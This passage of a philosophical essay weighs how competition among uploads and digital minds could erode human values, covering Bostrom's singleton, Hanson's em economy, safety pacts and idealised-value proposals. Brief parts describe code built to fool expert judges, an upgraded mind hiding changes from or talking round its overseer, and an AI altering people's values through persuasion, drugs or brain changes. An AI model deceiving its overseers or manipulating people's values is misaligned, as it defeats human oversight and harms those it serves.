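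His remaining reason is that everyone would want somebody else to pay. Suppose a million people each value the survival of eudaemonic life at 100 units, and saving it would cost each of them 10. They would all be better off if they all paid. But if one person's payment raises the chance of success by only one in a million, it is worth 0.0001 units to her and costs her 10. A purely self-interested person won't pay, and if everyone reasons the same way, the eudaemonic agents disappear.

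Even a war over resources would not necessarily wipe out the eudaemonic agents. Bostrom notes that the sides need not be eudaemonic agents against everyone else. If advanced minds could commit themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it, some eudaemonic agents might bargain for the eventual winner's protection. He regards war as a wasteful and dangerous way to reach a peace that people could set up in advance.

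### Taxes, subsidies and a singleton

Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, which would change which kinds of mind prosper. A ban would be wasteful, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get things done. Suppose uploads earn 110 if they hire out their arithmetic and 100 if they do it themselves, and half of them hire it out. A tax of 5 on each upload that hires, paid to one that does not, leaves both with 105, so giving up the faculty no longer brings any advantage. If hiring raised income from 100 to 150, uploads would still do it, because they would keep 145. Non-eudaemonic agents could still exist under this scheme, and some might be very useful. Unconscious robots, for example, could add more to total wealth than they took for themselves.

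A single country could not keep this up for long, because it would be taxing its most productive activities while its rivals did not. The rivals would grow faster, and selection among countries would undo what the country had achieved among its own citizens. If its leaders saw this coming, they might abandon the policy well before anyone overtook them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of great powers, and he thinks it could interfere very little in most people's lives.

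This remedy would make parity less necessary. If a law that everyone has to obey protects Dave's income and way of life, he has less reason to match the fastest minds. But lawmakers would have to decide which activities count as eudaemonic and stick to that decision while minds changed around them. They would also need to resist lobbying from the people they taxed. If a singleton's officials had outsourced their own judgment, it might go on protecting something it called human flourishing that the original humans would no longer recognise.

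Bostrom admits that a singleton could become a permanent, global oppressive regime. Assadi says in Hear This Idea that the Soviet Union collapsed partly because its leaders could see that other places were doing better, and a world regime would have nowhere else to compare itself with. Setting an end date could limit the danger, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, which would be sensible for decisions made in a hurry. But a tax that holds back selection works only while somebody enforces it, so a temporary singleton would need a successor that could keep enforcing it. Sotala expects every attempt at control to fail but doesn't explain why.

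### Three ways to stop the pressure

Assadi thinks three things could stop competition from deciding the future, including a world government and strong coordination among separate powers. In the 1970s, people who fished at Alanya in Turkey coordinated by dividing their waters into numbered spots, drawing lots for them and moving along one spot each day. Anyone who cheated would be taking somebody else's place, so the fishers could enforce the rules without an outside authority. Countries have coordinated in a similar way to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Bostrom would count a stable enough alliance as a singleton, so he and Assadi differ less here than their terms suggest.

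Better technology might make agreements easier to check, but it might also help people cheat. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that asked for code to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons. The code had to look honest to expert judges while secretly helping one side. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a real warhead, so a country could claim credit for destroying weapons it had kept. Uploads inspecting each other's minds for forbidden outsourcing would face a much harder version of this task.

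The remaining possibility is that defence is so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life for thousands of years partly because farmers could not reach them. Assadi suggests that space might eventually offer similar protection, since the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. Until then, a patient group could compete as hard as anyone, then start enjoying what it had won once it was safe. But it would have to keep its values intact throughout, and good defences would not stop a greedier group from claiming empty territory first.

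If none of these three things comes about, Assadi thinks an evolutionary future is unavoidable. This gives a minimum for its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of those)

He does not supply figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose the three probabilities are 70, 60 and 50 per cent. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. It could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The calculation leaves out the chance that humanity first dies out or loses control to AI. If that chance is 20 per cent, the minimum falls to 0.21 × 0.8, or about 17 per cent.

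The answer depends heavily on guesses that nobody can check. A commenter on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance that defence will have the advantage in space at perhaps 80 per cent. Using that figure lowers the last of the three probabilities from 50 to 20 per cent, and the overall estimate from 21 to 8.4 per cent. Someone who gave each safeguard an 80 per cent chance would get 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Assadi is right that dismissing an evolutionary future requires great confidence that at least one safeguard will exist, but three moderately optimistic guesses are enough to produce that confidence. He also says in Hear This Idea that anyone multiplying these probabilities should stipulate that the outcome is irreversible, since a civilisation might enter such a future and later find a way out.

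### Whether what people value might survive

Both scenarios are based on the assumption that keeping the traits people care about puts a mind at a large competitive disadvantage, but for some traits the disadvantage may be small. A mind that enjoyed its work would not have to choose between working and being happy, and engineers might be able to design one without removing much else. A desire for play might also take up very little memory and lie unused until there was no more territory to win. The disadvantage would still have to be very small, because even a slight one becomes decisive over enough rounds of copying.

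How uploads lost consciousness would also matter. If it happened at one identifiable step that somebody could detect, most people would refuse to take that step and could watch for anyone who did. They might even tolerate a few offenders, as societies tolerate some crime, and act only when the number grew. If the loss came in a million tiny steps, each person would have a good reason to take the next one, and nobody would know where to draw the line. Outsourcing would mostly happen in this gradual way, so it would be harder to police.

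In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Beren (2026) argues more boldly that human values came from fierce competition. Affection helps animals cooperate, play helps them learn, and anger discourages cheats. Competition also doesn't always leave a single winner. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet there are many kinds, partly because when one type becomes common, evolution favors others that can beat it. A society of competing digital minds might therefore develop friendship and fairness again without anyone planning it.

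This would require conditions that digital minds may not meet. Beren thinks the minds must be roughly equal in power, remember how others have treated them, have something to gain from trade and be unable to calculate everything. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out exactly when stealing would pay. A mind that could work it out might cooperate only while it was profitable and have no values in the ordinary sense. Digital minds might also not need a sense of fairness if they could read each other's thoughts, or friends if they could merge.

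A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *when does competition lead to recognisable values* worries that calling such drives "human values" is a sleight of hand. The objection is serious for anyone applying the values test. Dave loves his own daughter and certain pieces of music. If unrelated minds a thousand years later love their own children and their own music, that world may be good, but it has not kept Dave's values. Wolves also form attachments, but nobody thinks a wolf carries on a person's commitments.

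Schwitzgebel accepts much of Bostrom's picture of competition but finds it less bleak. His *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) responds to Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia*, about a world in which technology can supply almost anything people want. Schwitzgebel thinks such a world would be unstable. Once one lineage of self-copying minds reproduces faster than it dies, its numbers grow exponentially, and everyone else has to compete with it for resources, including those who don't want to reproduce. Those resources would be finite even for a civilisation that used 99.99 per cent of the energy within its reach and expanded at 99.99 per cent of the speed of light.

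Schwitzgebel thinks the competition need not be hostile. Selection might favour loyalty, benevolence or great artistic taste, and superintelligent minds might cooperate on vast and beautiful projects. Struggle would also save people from the boredom of having nothing difficult left to do. He offers these as possibilities, and Bostrom's point that copies don't need mates is an objection to the one that depends on choosing them. If Schwitzgebel is right about instability, a singleton could not relax after an early success, because one lineage that escaped its control could start the competition again. Even if none of Dave's copies wanted to see his daughter, they might then survive by becoming loyal and inspiring to the minds they worked with, and have plenty to strive for.

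## Hanson's economy of copied human minds

Bostrom's uploads lose faculties or pleasures that people care about, while those the economist Robin Hanson describes keep most of both. Nearly all of Hanson's uploads are copies of a very small number of people. Hanson worked out the basic economics in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and expanded it into a book-length forecast in *The Age of Em* (2016), "em" being his word for a brain emulation.

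Both works assume that emulations arrive before human-level AI, so human labour is still in demand. Hanson relied partly on AI experts he had met, who told him that their fields had covered only 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human intelligence in twenty years. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) complains that Hanson preferred these conversations to published surveys of AI researchers, which gave much earlier dates, and apparently asked no neuroscientists about emulation. AI has since advanced much faster than the experts implied, and nobody has emulated a human brain, so Hanson's order of events now looks unlikely. His scenario still helps to separate the effects of copying people from the effects of redesigning them.

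### Cheap copies and low wages

In Hanson's 1994 example, an upload who works as a contract lawyer doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have all her training but none of her possessions, and would need to find its own job. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its hardware, as long as its wages would cover the repayments.

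Each copy competes with the other contract lawyers and pushes their wages down. Suppose, with invented figures, that the work pays 1,000 a year and running an upload costs 100. Most uploads refuse to make copies that would earn less than 500, but this lawyer would accept 120. Once the wage falls to 500, the others stop copying themselves, but she continues until it reaches 120. By then most contract lawyers are copies of her, and many of her old colleagues have had to find other work. Hanson thinks a handful of people like her in each trade would be enough to push wages down this way, provided they couldn't conspire to keep wages up and nobody forcibly stopped them. Investors would speed this up by lending to "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay.

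In his book, Hanson estimates that once engineers have scanned a thousand people who compete for jobs and found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will drop to within about a factor of four of what it costs to run an em (an emulated human mind). Skilled workers lose most of their extra pay, because an employer can copy a brilliant surgeon as easily as anyone else. Ems are poor in that they must work perhaps twelve hours a day to pay for their hardware, but they don't go hungry or fall ill, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings.

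A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, though ems can practically run anywhere from a million times slower to a million times faster. The em economy doubles roughly every month, or even every few weeks, while today's economy takes about fifteen years. Monthly doubling would multiply output by about 4,000 in one year and by nearly 17 million in two. But a month feels like 83 years to a typical em, so growth would seem to it to be less than 1 per cent a year. According to the book's *Introduction*, the era may last only a year or two but seem like several millennia to its inhabitants. At a thousand times human speed, it would seem more like one or two millennia.

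### A thousand people out of billions

Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan. In 1994 he thought copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job. By 2016 he expected most ems to belong to the thousand or so most productive clans. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes billions or even trillions of ems in each clan. That is too many for Hanson's main scenario, which has a total population of many billions and perhaps trillions. With a trillion ems and a thousand clans, the average clan would have a billion members.

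Competition for jobs selects Hanson's thousand founders, so they would reflect the range of human values less accurately than an ordinary opinion poll, which samples about as many people at random. He compares them to Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state, and expects them to be unusually hard-working, agreeable, religious and likely to be married. Suppose that 30 per cent of people alive today would choose a quiet life over any career, but only 1 per cent of the founders would. If all the clans were the same size, then even if nobody changed their mind, the share of the population with that preference would fall from 30 per cent to 1 per cent.

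Ems would be easy to recognise as people, because they remember a past, make friends, fall in love, and feel pride and shame. Hanson thinks brains are too complicated to redesign much, so almost all ems stay near the normal range of human psychology. Their strangest habit is making "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire to a very slow speed. At any moment most ems are spurs. An em deciding whether to end a spur asks "Do I want to remember this?" rather than whether to die. This attitude could come from selection rather than persuasion, because people horrified by ending spurs would make few of them and lose work to those who weren't.

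If we set aside the earlier doubts about whether an upload is conscious or the same person, copies of a founder called John pass the tests of person and values as well as any upload could. Each remembers his childhood and, at least when new, cares about what he cared about. Dave, who liked long evenings with his daughter, was never worth copying at the going wage. Almost no ems hold Dave's values, though none has given them up. A parliament of only surgeons would have the same fault, since every member would be human but nobody would expect their votes to show what humanity wanted.

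Ordinary people would fall far short of parity with ems, but Hanson expects them to live comfortably on their investments, far from the em cities. Their wealth would grow rapidly but make up a shrinking share of the total. In 1994 he advised anyone unwilling to be copied on a large scale to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". Their comfort depends on ems respecting the property of people who think a thousand times more slowly than they do. Hanson hopes they will, because the same institutions would protect ems from one another, and because retired ems would also be slow and living on savings.

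The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson makes the ems too appealing. Writing for Econlib in 2016, he asks why employers wouldn't copy the most robot-like people they could find, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. Hanson's 1994 remark about extreme and pliable values seems to support Caplan. Their underlying disagreement is about which people do the best work. The answer could vary between jobs, since a firm might want a charming negotiator with many friends but an accountant with none.

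### Hanson's defence of changed values

Hanson knows that many readers will dislike this future, but he replies that their ancestors would have disliked the present. Foragers lived in small bands that shared food and resisted anyone who tried to dominate them. Farmers accepted property, rank and harder, duller work. Industrial societies have returned to some of the foragers' values, including leisure and tolerance, while accepting more orders at work than most farmers would have. Hanson attributes these changes less to moral progress than to people adapting to new circumstances. He thinks readers who are glad their ancestors failed to fix values permanently should hesitate before trying to do so themselves.

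In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, Hanson compares such readers to parents who are thinking of disowning a child for refusing to fight in a war or working for a cigarette manufacturer. He says the parents should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking was ever one of their core values, or only an opinion they adopted to support a deeper value. They should also study the child's life from the child's point of view. If they still want to disown the child, Hanson says he can't confidently call them wrong.

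This is good advice for parents, whose child already exists and has a claim on them. But people deciding whether to permit an em economy would be choosing which beings to create, and they could decide not to create a trillion copies of John without abandoning anyone. Hanson's comparison fits better once ems exist.

Hanson has since applied the idea of descent to AI. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". He defines genes broadly, as whatever parts of a creature code for its behaviour and that of its descendants, and argues that natural selection favours instincts that support descendants even when they are very different. But what natural selection favours is a poor guide to what anyone should want. Hanson himself considers the small families of rich countries a biological mistake, yet few parents with two children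 think they were wrong not to have many more.

The word "our" is also misleading in the em scenario. Hanson writes that the descendants of only a tiny fraction of humans would dominate the new society. Dave might regard John's copies as he regards a stranger's grandchildren, with goodwill but no sense that they continue his line.

Hanson also argues that stopping value change would be hard and dangerous. Selection needs only variety and unequal reproduction, so ending it would require controlling almost all reproduction everywhere. Weaker rules could make things worse. If each clan could legally run only ten copies, for example, clans good at hiding an eleventh would spread. Similar reasoning led Bostrom to consider a singleton, but Hanson thinks coordination on this scale is far beyond anyone's present abilities. In 1994 he argued that delaying uploads would increase inequality, because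 cheaper computers would let the first few uploads copy themselves faster and leave less room for latecomers.

Hanson is right that freezing values would take a frighteningly powerful government. People who only wanted a more varied em population could try something less drastic, such as paying to run ems no employer would copy. Such a scheme would still have to survive competition from places without it. Hanson does not rule out such efforts. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he says he is forecasting what will probably happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it.

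### Alexander, Bostrom and the next set of changes

Alexander enjoyed the book and accepts much of its economics, but he distrusts people who say they welcome whatever values the future brings. He thinks they usually imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science-fiction story set in a pleasant future where rape was legal, which made readers furious with its author for imagining it. He credits Hanson with describing a future whose values really are upsetting, but sees no duty to accept it. He admits that he holds "provincial arbitrary values" and says he would still defend them because they are his.

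Assadi's point about farming applies directly to Hanson's historical argument. People who live after a change tend to approve of it, so the approval of future ems doesn't settle what people should do now.

Alexander also worries that the recognisable humans would be only a stage. He expects employers to tweak minds much more than Hanson predicts, using simulated stimulants to keep workers' minds from wandering and perhaps controlling their reward centres directly. He imagines the economy gradually losing everyone with purposes of their own. In his example, a battery company replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Later its human shareholders and customers disappear too, until it makes batteries only for lorries that supply other automated companies. Alexander thinks an em economy that made full use of mind tweaks would hardly differ from this.

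Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human traits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and wandering minds notice problems and opportunities that a narrow focus would miss. Love and sex help people form relationships, which also matter at work. Competitive firms would therefore have reason to repair and reuse these traits instead of removing them. He adds that Alexander, a psychiatrist who also writes long essays, is the kind of person an em economy would copy, more or less as he is, but he offers no long-term assurances.

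A commenter beneath Hanson's reply points out that a company would prefer an em that did the same work with 10 per cent less computing. Where wages barely cover hardware, that saving could let one altered em take over an industry, and researchers would earn a fortune by finding the next such saving. Hanson's wage forecast assumes a thousand useful tweaks. His reply makes it plausible that early ems would be rounded people, but gives less reason to expect this after a thousand subjective years of such research.

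Hanson says that to most ems it would seem good to be an em. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a part of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) explains why that might or might not be true. Once engineers can adjust moods, ems' well-being would depend on which mood the owners of capital find most productive. If joyful eagerness makes the best workers, the em era could be close to paradise. But cheerfulness may have evolved partly to impress other people, and an anxious determination to avoid mistakes might earn more. Bostrom says nobody knows whether ems would suffer, so he wants someone to have the power to step in if things go badly. A society would have to create that power before knowing whether it was needed. In the long run, competition might also produce workers who were not conscious at all, a danger he had also raised with outsourcing.

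### Whether the past is a fair precedent

Hanson's defence depends on the arrival of ems being similar to the arrival of farming or industry, and some of his own evidence counts against this. When humans first appeared, all but one subspecies died out. Of the lost subspecies, the Neanderthals contributed the most to the DNA of people today, but only a few per cent. Farming was less brutal, because many foragers became farmers or had children with them. Industry began in England, but neighbouring countries soon shared in the gains. Hanson sees a trend towards wider sharing here and says the em transition would break it. Judged by how many lines continue into the new era, that transition would resemble the end of the Neanderthals more than the Industrial Revolution, although the people left behind would be rich.

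Values would also change differently. Hanson argued in 1994 that the world now changes too fast for Darwinian selection to keep up, and that uploading would let selection catch up. Copies inherit values much more reliably than children do, so ideas spreading from person to person would have less influence. A farmer's son who moved to a factory town could hear arguments, try the new life and partly change his mind. In an em economy, people who disagreed would mostly have fewer copies. Past generations also changed their values for many bad reasons, but good reasons could play at least some part.

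Hanson can answer the point about speed, because an era that is brief for humans lasts a very long time for the ems. They would find their world more stable than people find this one, and change per subjective lifetime might be modest. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that even without a sudden AI takeover, people should expect descendants with different values and more power, perhaps soon enough to come into conflict with people now alive. He thinks much of the fear of AI is fear of this. The essay *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* reconstructs his complaint as a charge of partiality, since on this reading AIs are no more likely than future humans to commit mass murder or to have worthless aims.

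But the speed also matters to people outside the em economy. Farming took thousands of years to spread, while the em era would last two years. Those people would have only that long to notice that a thousand clans were deciding the future, and to object.

People disagree about how far human values can change. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts a debate in which the researcher Katja Grace suggested that people have core values, such as experiencing happiness, that have hardly changed and may be held in place by biology. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than people do now, and that anthropology shows how changeable humans are. If Grace is right, ems would keep some of this biological constraint on their values because they copy the brain, but they would lose whatever part of it depends on having a body that ages and gets hungry.

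### Cultural drift

Hanson has recently become alarmed about value change himself. The summary of an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, calls cultural evolution humanity's superpower and adds that "we broke it". *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises his argument that the world has far fewer distinct cultures than it used to, and that they change much faster, mainly because of activism and contests for status among elites. He also argues that selection has weakened, so bad customs no longer die out with the societies that adopt them. Falling birth rates are his clearest example. He predicts that population will shrink, that innovation will stop in roughly 50 to 100 years, and that this civilisation will eventually fall as Rome did.

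This position is consistent with Hanson's earlier advice not to disown strange descendants, because he was already calling the present a "dreamtime" in 2016, a brief rich period in which people can keep habits that leave them with fewer descendants. Changes in values worry him when nothing corrects them, but not when they happen because the new values help a society last. On his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, he warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. The post "Directed Culture Trials" discusses this problem.

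Hanson has also said he is a little more optimistic about drift if ems or human-level AI arrive before the decline. Fierce competition among ems would bring back the selection that he thinks modern culture lacks. But that selection would favour whatever helped a clan to multiply, and by that measure Dave's evenings with his daughter are a mistake. Dave could agree with all of Hanson's diagnosis and still prefer a civilisation that risked decline to one that lasted because it had stopped making people like him.

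## Agreements that let a person undo an upgrade

Dave might accept some upgrades if he could reverse any that went wrong. In a footnote to *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom proposes such an arrangement, which he calls a safety pact. Before an upgrade, a person gives agents he trusts the power to reverse it if they believe it has changed him in a way he would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could instead copy himself and make the unmodified copy his overseer, with authority to undo the changes "within some interval" if it judges them to be for the worse.

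Suppose Dave is an upload who wants a new mental faculty for engineering. He makes a copy of himself, installs the faculty and lives with it for a month while the copy watches. During that month he starts to see less of his daughter. He may love her as before but have realized that she finds his visits tiring, or he may have stopped caring about her. A good overseer would leave Dave alone in the first case and restore him in the second.

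The footnote contains two slightly different standards. Trusted agents have to predict what Dave would have approved of before the upgrade, while a copy judges for itself whether he has got worse. A copy that had watched him for a month might accept something that Dave would have refused on the first day.

How long the overseer has to decide also matters. Restoring the saved version after a month would erase a month of Dave's life, but after ten years it would erase ten years of memories and friendships. By then the upgraded Dave would have interests of his own, and he might plead with the overseer to leave him as he is. A short interval is kinder, but the overseer might not notice in any single month a loss that builds up slowly over many upgrades.

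### Gandhi and the pills

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Alexander, 2012) describes this kind of slow loss. Gandhi, a pacifist, refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, because he doesn't want the deaths that would follow. He then accepts $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent, because he would be hardly any more dangerous and could give the money to charity.

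Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi would, on reflection, take five pills and stop, with $5 million and 95 per cent of his pacifism. But the 95 per cent Gandhi then decides about the sixth pill, and because he cares slightly less about pacifism, 90 per cent seems fine to him. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor up to 5 per cent more murderous than himself, he ends up murdering without restraint. If each pill removes one percentage point of his original reluctance to murder, as Alexander seems to assume, this takes 100 pills and earns him $100 million. If each pill instead removed 1 per cent of what was left, the slide would take longer, and he would still have 37 per cent after 100 pills.

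Nobody deceives Gandhi, and every version of him approves of the next. Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to choose an arbitrary stopping point in advance and commit to it. He could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. After five pills, the 95 per cent Gandhi will want to set the stopping point at 90 per cent instead. A commenter in *Value learners and wireheading* notes that when an agent restricts what its later self can do, people call it "forward thinking" if they approve of the earlier agent's values and "self-sabotage" if they don't.

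The later Gandhi has his own reason to keep the oath. He would accept being at 90 per cent but not at 85, and he can foresee wanting to go to 85 once he is at 90. Alexander makes a similar point about staying up to play a computer game. Ten more minutes always seems better than stopping, so the player should compare stopping at midnight with playing all night. Alexander assumes that every Gandhi with more than 5 per cent of his pacifism left would be horrified to end up a murderer. If so, any of them could stop if he looked far enough ahead.

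Dave's position is harder because nobody can tell him how much he loses with each upgrade. Gandhi knows that a pill takes 1 per cent of a single trait, but the figure of 98 per cent for the links Dave kept at each upgrade was invented. A commitment works best at a line that everyone can see, and the limit of human ability is one candidate. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, reports that the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts enhancement to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans and rejects anything far beyond them. Dave could recognise that line fairly easily, but if he stopped there he would never reach parity.

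### The previous self or the original self

A safety pact has to specify which earlier self judges each change. If each version of Gandhi answers only to the one before, the pact permits the whole series of changes, whereas he stops at 95 per cent if every version answers to the original. The original's veto is harder to justify when the original is someone who ought to change.

In the post *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a version of himself who wants to be more altruistic. His successors extend their concern to all sentient creatures and then to all living things, and the seventh hates to see even objects destroyed. One commenter points out that if people could veto any future values they now find objectionable, a profound racist would never accept a version of himself who wasn't racist. Another compares people who worry about such changes to children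 who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, and who treat growing up as a problem to solve.

The commenter who raised the case of the racist suggests a compromise in which a person's values may move only two or three steps from where they are now. If a step is the 5 points that each version of Gandhi finds comfortable, three steps would take him down to 85 per cent. That is further than the original Gandhi wanted, but still far from murder. A mild racist might get most of the way to fairness in the same three steps. The commenter would also let people change the number of steps later, judging by the values they held by then, though a Gandhi at 85 per cent might well vote for more.

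The original self could also keep his veto but use it only after hearing the case for the change. One commenter imagines an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for black people on the grounds that women would be next, and thinks that Armstrong's first version, like that man, should have no vote on the final values until he has been through all the arguments that led to them. Someone else proposes simulating a debate between the first version and the seventh, and keeping the new values if the first version is convinced. Others ask whether convincing him by hypnosis or clever manipulation would count. The proposer answers that neither side may use methods that the other would consider unfair if he knew all the facts, but another commenter replies that working out which facts are morally relevant is a big part of the original problem.

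This seems to me the best of the designs because it would let the racist learn and would probably stop Gandhi, who is offered money to take the pills but no arguments for taking them.

 It depends, though, on how much the original self can grasp about a life he has not lived.

### Choosing before the change

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that the usual way of making decisions fails for some experiences, such as having a child. Under standard decision theory, a person should choose the option with the highest expected value. But she doesn't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, and she may only be able to learn this by becoming one. Having a child may also change what she values, and so how she judges the choice.

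Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* contrasts decisions that might change a person's values with deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. The umbrella decision depends on how likely rain is, how much the walker values staying dry and how much she dislikes carrying things, none of which will change because she carries the umbrella. Adopting a child or emigrating might change what she cares about, so she has to decide whether her present or her future values should guide her.

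Blackford applies the problem to radical enhancement, which would change the standards by which people later judged their decision. He thinks people plausibly have no alternative to acting on their current desires and values. Those values include some openness to change, which is how people cope with parenthood and emigration, but he doubts that this is enough for something so dramatic and unprecedented. He therefore sees some reason to proceed in small steps. This would let Dave learn from each upgrade before choosing the next, which helps with Paul's problem but not with Gandhi's, since Gandhi also proceeds in small steps.

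A safety pact could also help with Paul's problem if the overseers could remove an upgrade and leave Dave his memories of it. He would then know more about it than someone who had never tried it. But he might remember designing a bridge and no longer understand why he had enjoyed it so much. Prinz similarly doubted that a person returning from an upload could report reliably on what it had been like.

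### What an ideal version would want

The overseers might try to make up for Dave's ignorance by asking what he would want if he understood everything. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the idea with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this helps him more by handing him box B.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for all of humanity. An AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, where the results for different people converge. Fred's case is easy because he already knows what he wants and lacks only one fact. Extrapolation is much harder when a person's wants conflict or when learning changes them.

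*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. Carlsmith had found the view attractive, but he argues that different ways of idealising someone, of which there are many, may give different answers.

The order in which a person learns things could affect their values. Carlsmith imagines meeting someone who loves the Stoics, following her to another city and ending up with her libertarian friends. A different chance meeting would have led to different values. A commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* says he might care more about others after hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, and less after a hundred stories of people treating one another badly. An AI that could tell him only some of what it knew would have to choose which stories he heard, and that choice could affect how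 much he cared.

Procedures also differ in which desires they change. Suppose Dave wants a rival to fail but wishes he didn't want that. Most people would expect an ideal Dave to have lost the spiteful desire, but Carlsmith asks why a wish about a desire should automatically override the desire. A commenter under Armstrong's post contrasts extrapolation, which changes ordinary desires to fit higher-level ones, with a process that adjusts both until they agree. The second process would probably change Dave less.

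There is also no obvious point at which to stop checking. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself spending a thousand years on a question and accepting no step of reasoning that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of thought. He then wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years.

An upgraded person's approval of the procedure can't settle whether it was a good one. Carlsmith argues that such approval is too easy to produce, because someone who brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips could also make him describe the experience as seeing the light. His subtler example is a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may regard the novel as brainwashing before reading it, but will regard it as insight afterwards. One possible test for brainwashing is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever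 its content, as it would for a hypnotist who could make people believe anything. But the novel might pass this test, because it might work only because of what it says, while people's love for their own families would fail it, because the same process would have led them to love almost any family.

Approval from a later self is poor evidence that the earlier self's values have survived. Approval from the self just before a change is somewhat better, because it shows that the person consented. In the murder-pill thought experiment, Gandhi approves of each pill both before and after taking it, but he still becomes a murderer.

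Yudkowsky's requirement of convergence would help if most reasonable procedures led to the same result. Armstrong suspects that such convergence could be a bad sign. If ten trillion moral starting points led to only a thousand end points, he thinks the procedure would be determining the result more than people's starting values would. A commenter disagrees, because good searches often have many starting points and few acceptable end points. Convergence would not comfort Dave if the shared values gave his daughter no special importance.

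Carlsmith allows that the many ideal versions of a person might still agree on a good deal. Hardly any version of him, for example, would devote itself to maximising helium or eating bricks. Dave could therefore write a modest agreement under which the overseers reversed only changes that nearly every plausible version of him would reject. It would let him change a fair amount, but it should stop a Gandhi well before he started killing. Anything stricter would require Dave to decide what must not change, and Carlsmith thinks such choices are unavoidable. If Dave wants a clause about loving his daughter, he can include one without first proving that an ideal Dave would agree.

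### Overseers who fall behind

The overseer also has to understand the mind it is judging. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is made of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, which embody concepts that ordinary Joe cannot grasp. Galaxy Joe says the patterns are a bit like happiness, but that the closest short answer to whether they are conscious is no. Ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe calls that a terrible mistake.

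An unmodified copy of Dave could face the same choice between reversing the upgrade, and perhaps losing something valuable, and trusting an explanation it couldn't check. If the copy were upgraded so that it could check, someone would have to judge that upgrade too. Yudkowsky joked under Armstrong's post that if he showed an AI the chain of altruists as an example of what not to do, it would ask him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule. Another commenter added that Yudkowsky would then ask the AI to make him a little smarter so he could answer, and the AI would agree and ask him for the rule that determines which upgrades are safe.

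Speed makes supervision even harder. If the upgraded Dave runs a thousand times faster than the copy overseeing him, a one-week review gives him about nineteen years to change further. The copy could pause him during the review, but he would then fall behind everyone still running. He might also be clever enough to hide a change or talk the copy out of reversing it, so the copy would need control of his hardware as well as a legal right to intervene.

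Even without such tricks, careful people would fall behind because of the delay. Suppose that AI systems double their abilities every year, and that Dave could keep pace except that his overseer takes six months to review each doubling. After six years, the AI systems have doubled six times and are 64 times as capable as they were at the start. Dave has doubled four times and is 16 times as capable, which puts him at a quarter of their level. After twelve years, he is at a sixteenth of their level. Rivals who don't mind how their values change can skip the reviews, so Dave could keep his pact only if a singleton imposed similar delays on everyone, or if he gave up on parity.

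### When an AI can change what people want

Dave might leave his own mind alone and rely on an AI built to give people what they want. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that realistic models of human values treat those values as malleable, and a powerful AI could have many ways to change them, including persuasion, drugs and direct alterations to the brain.

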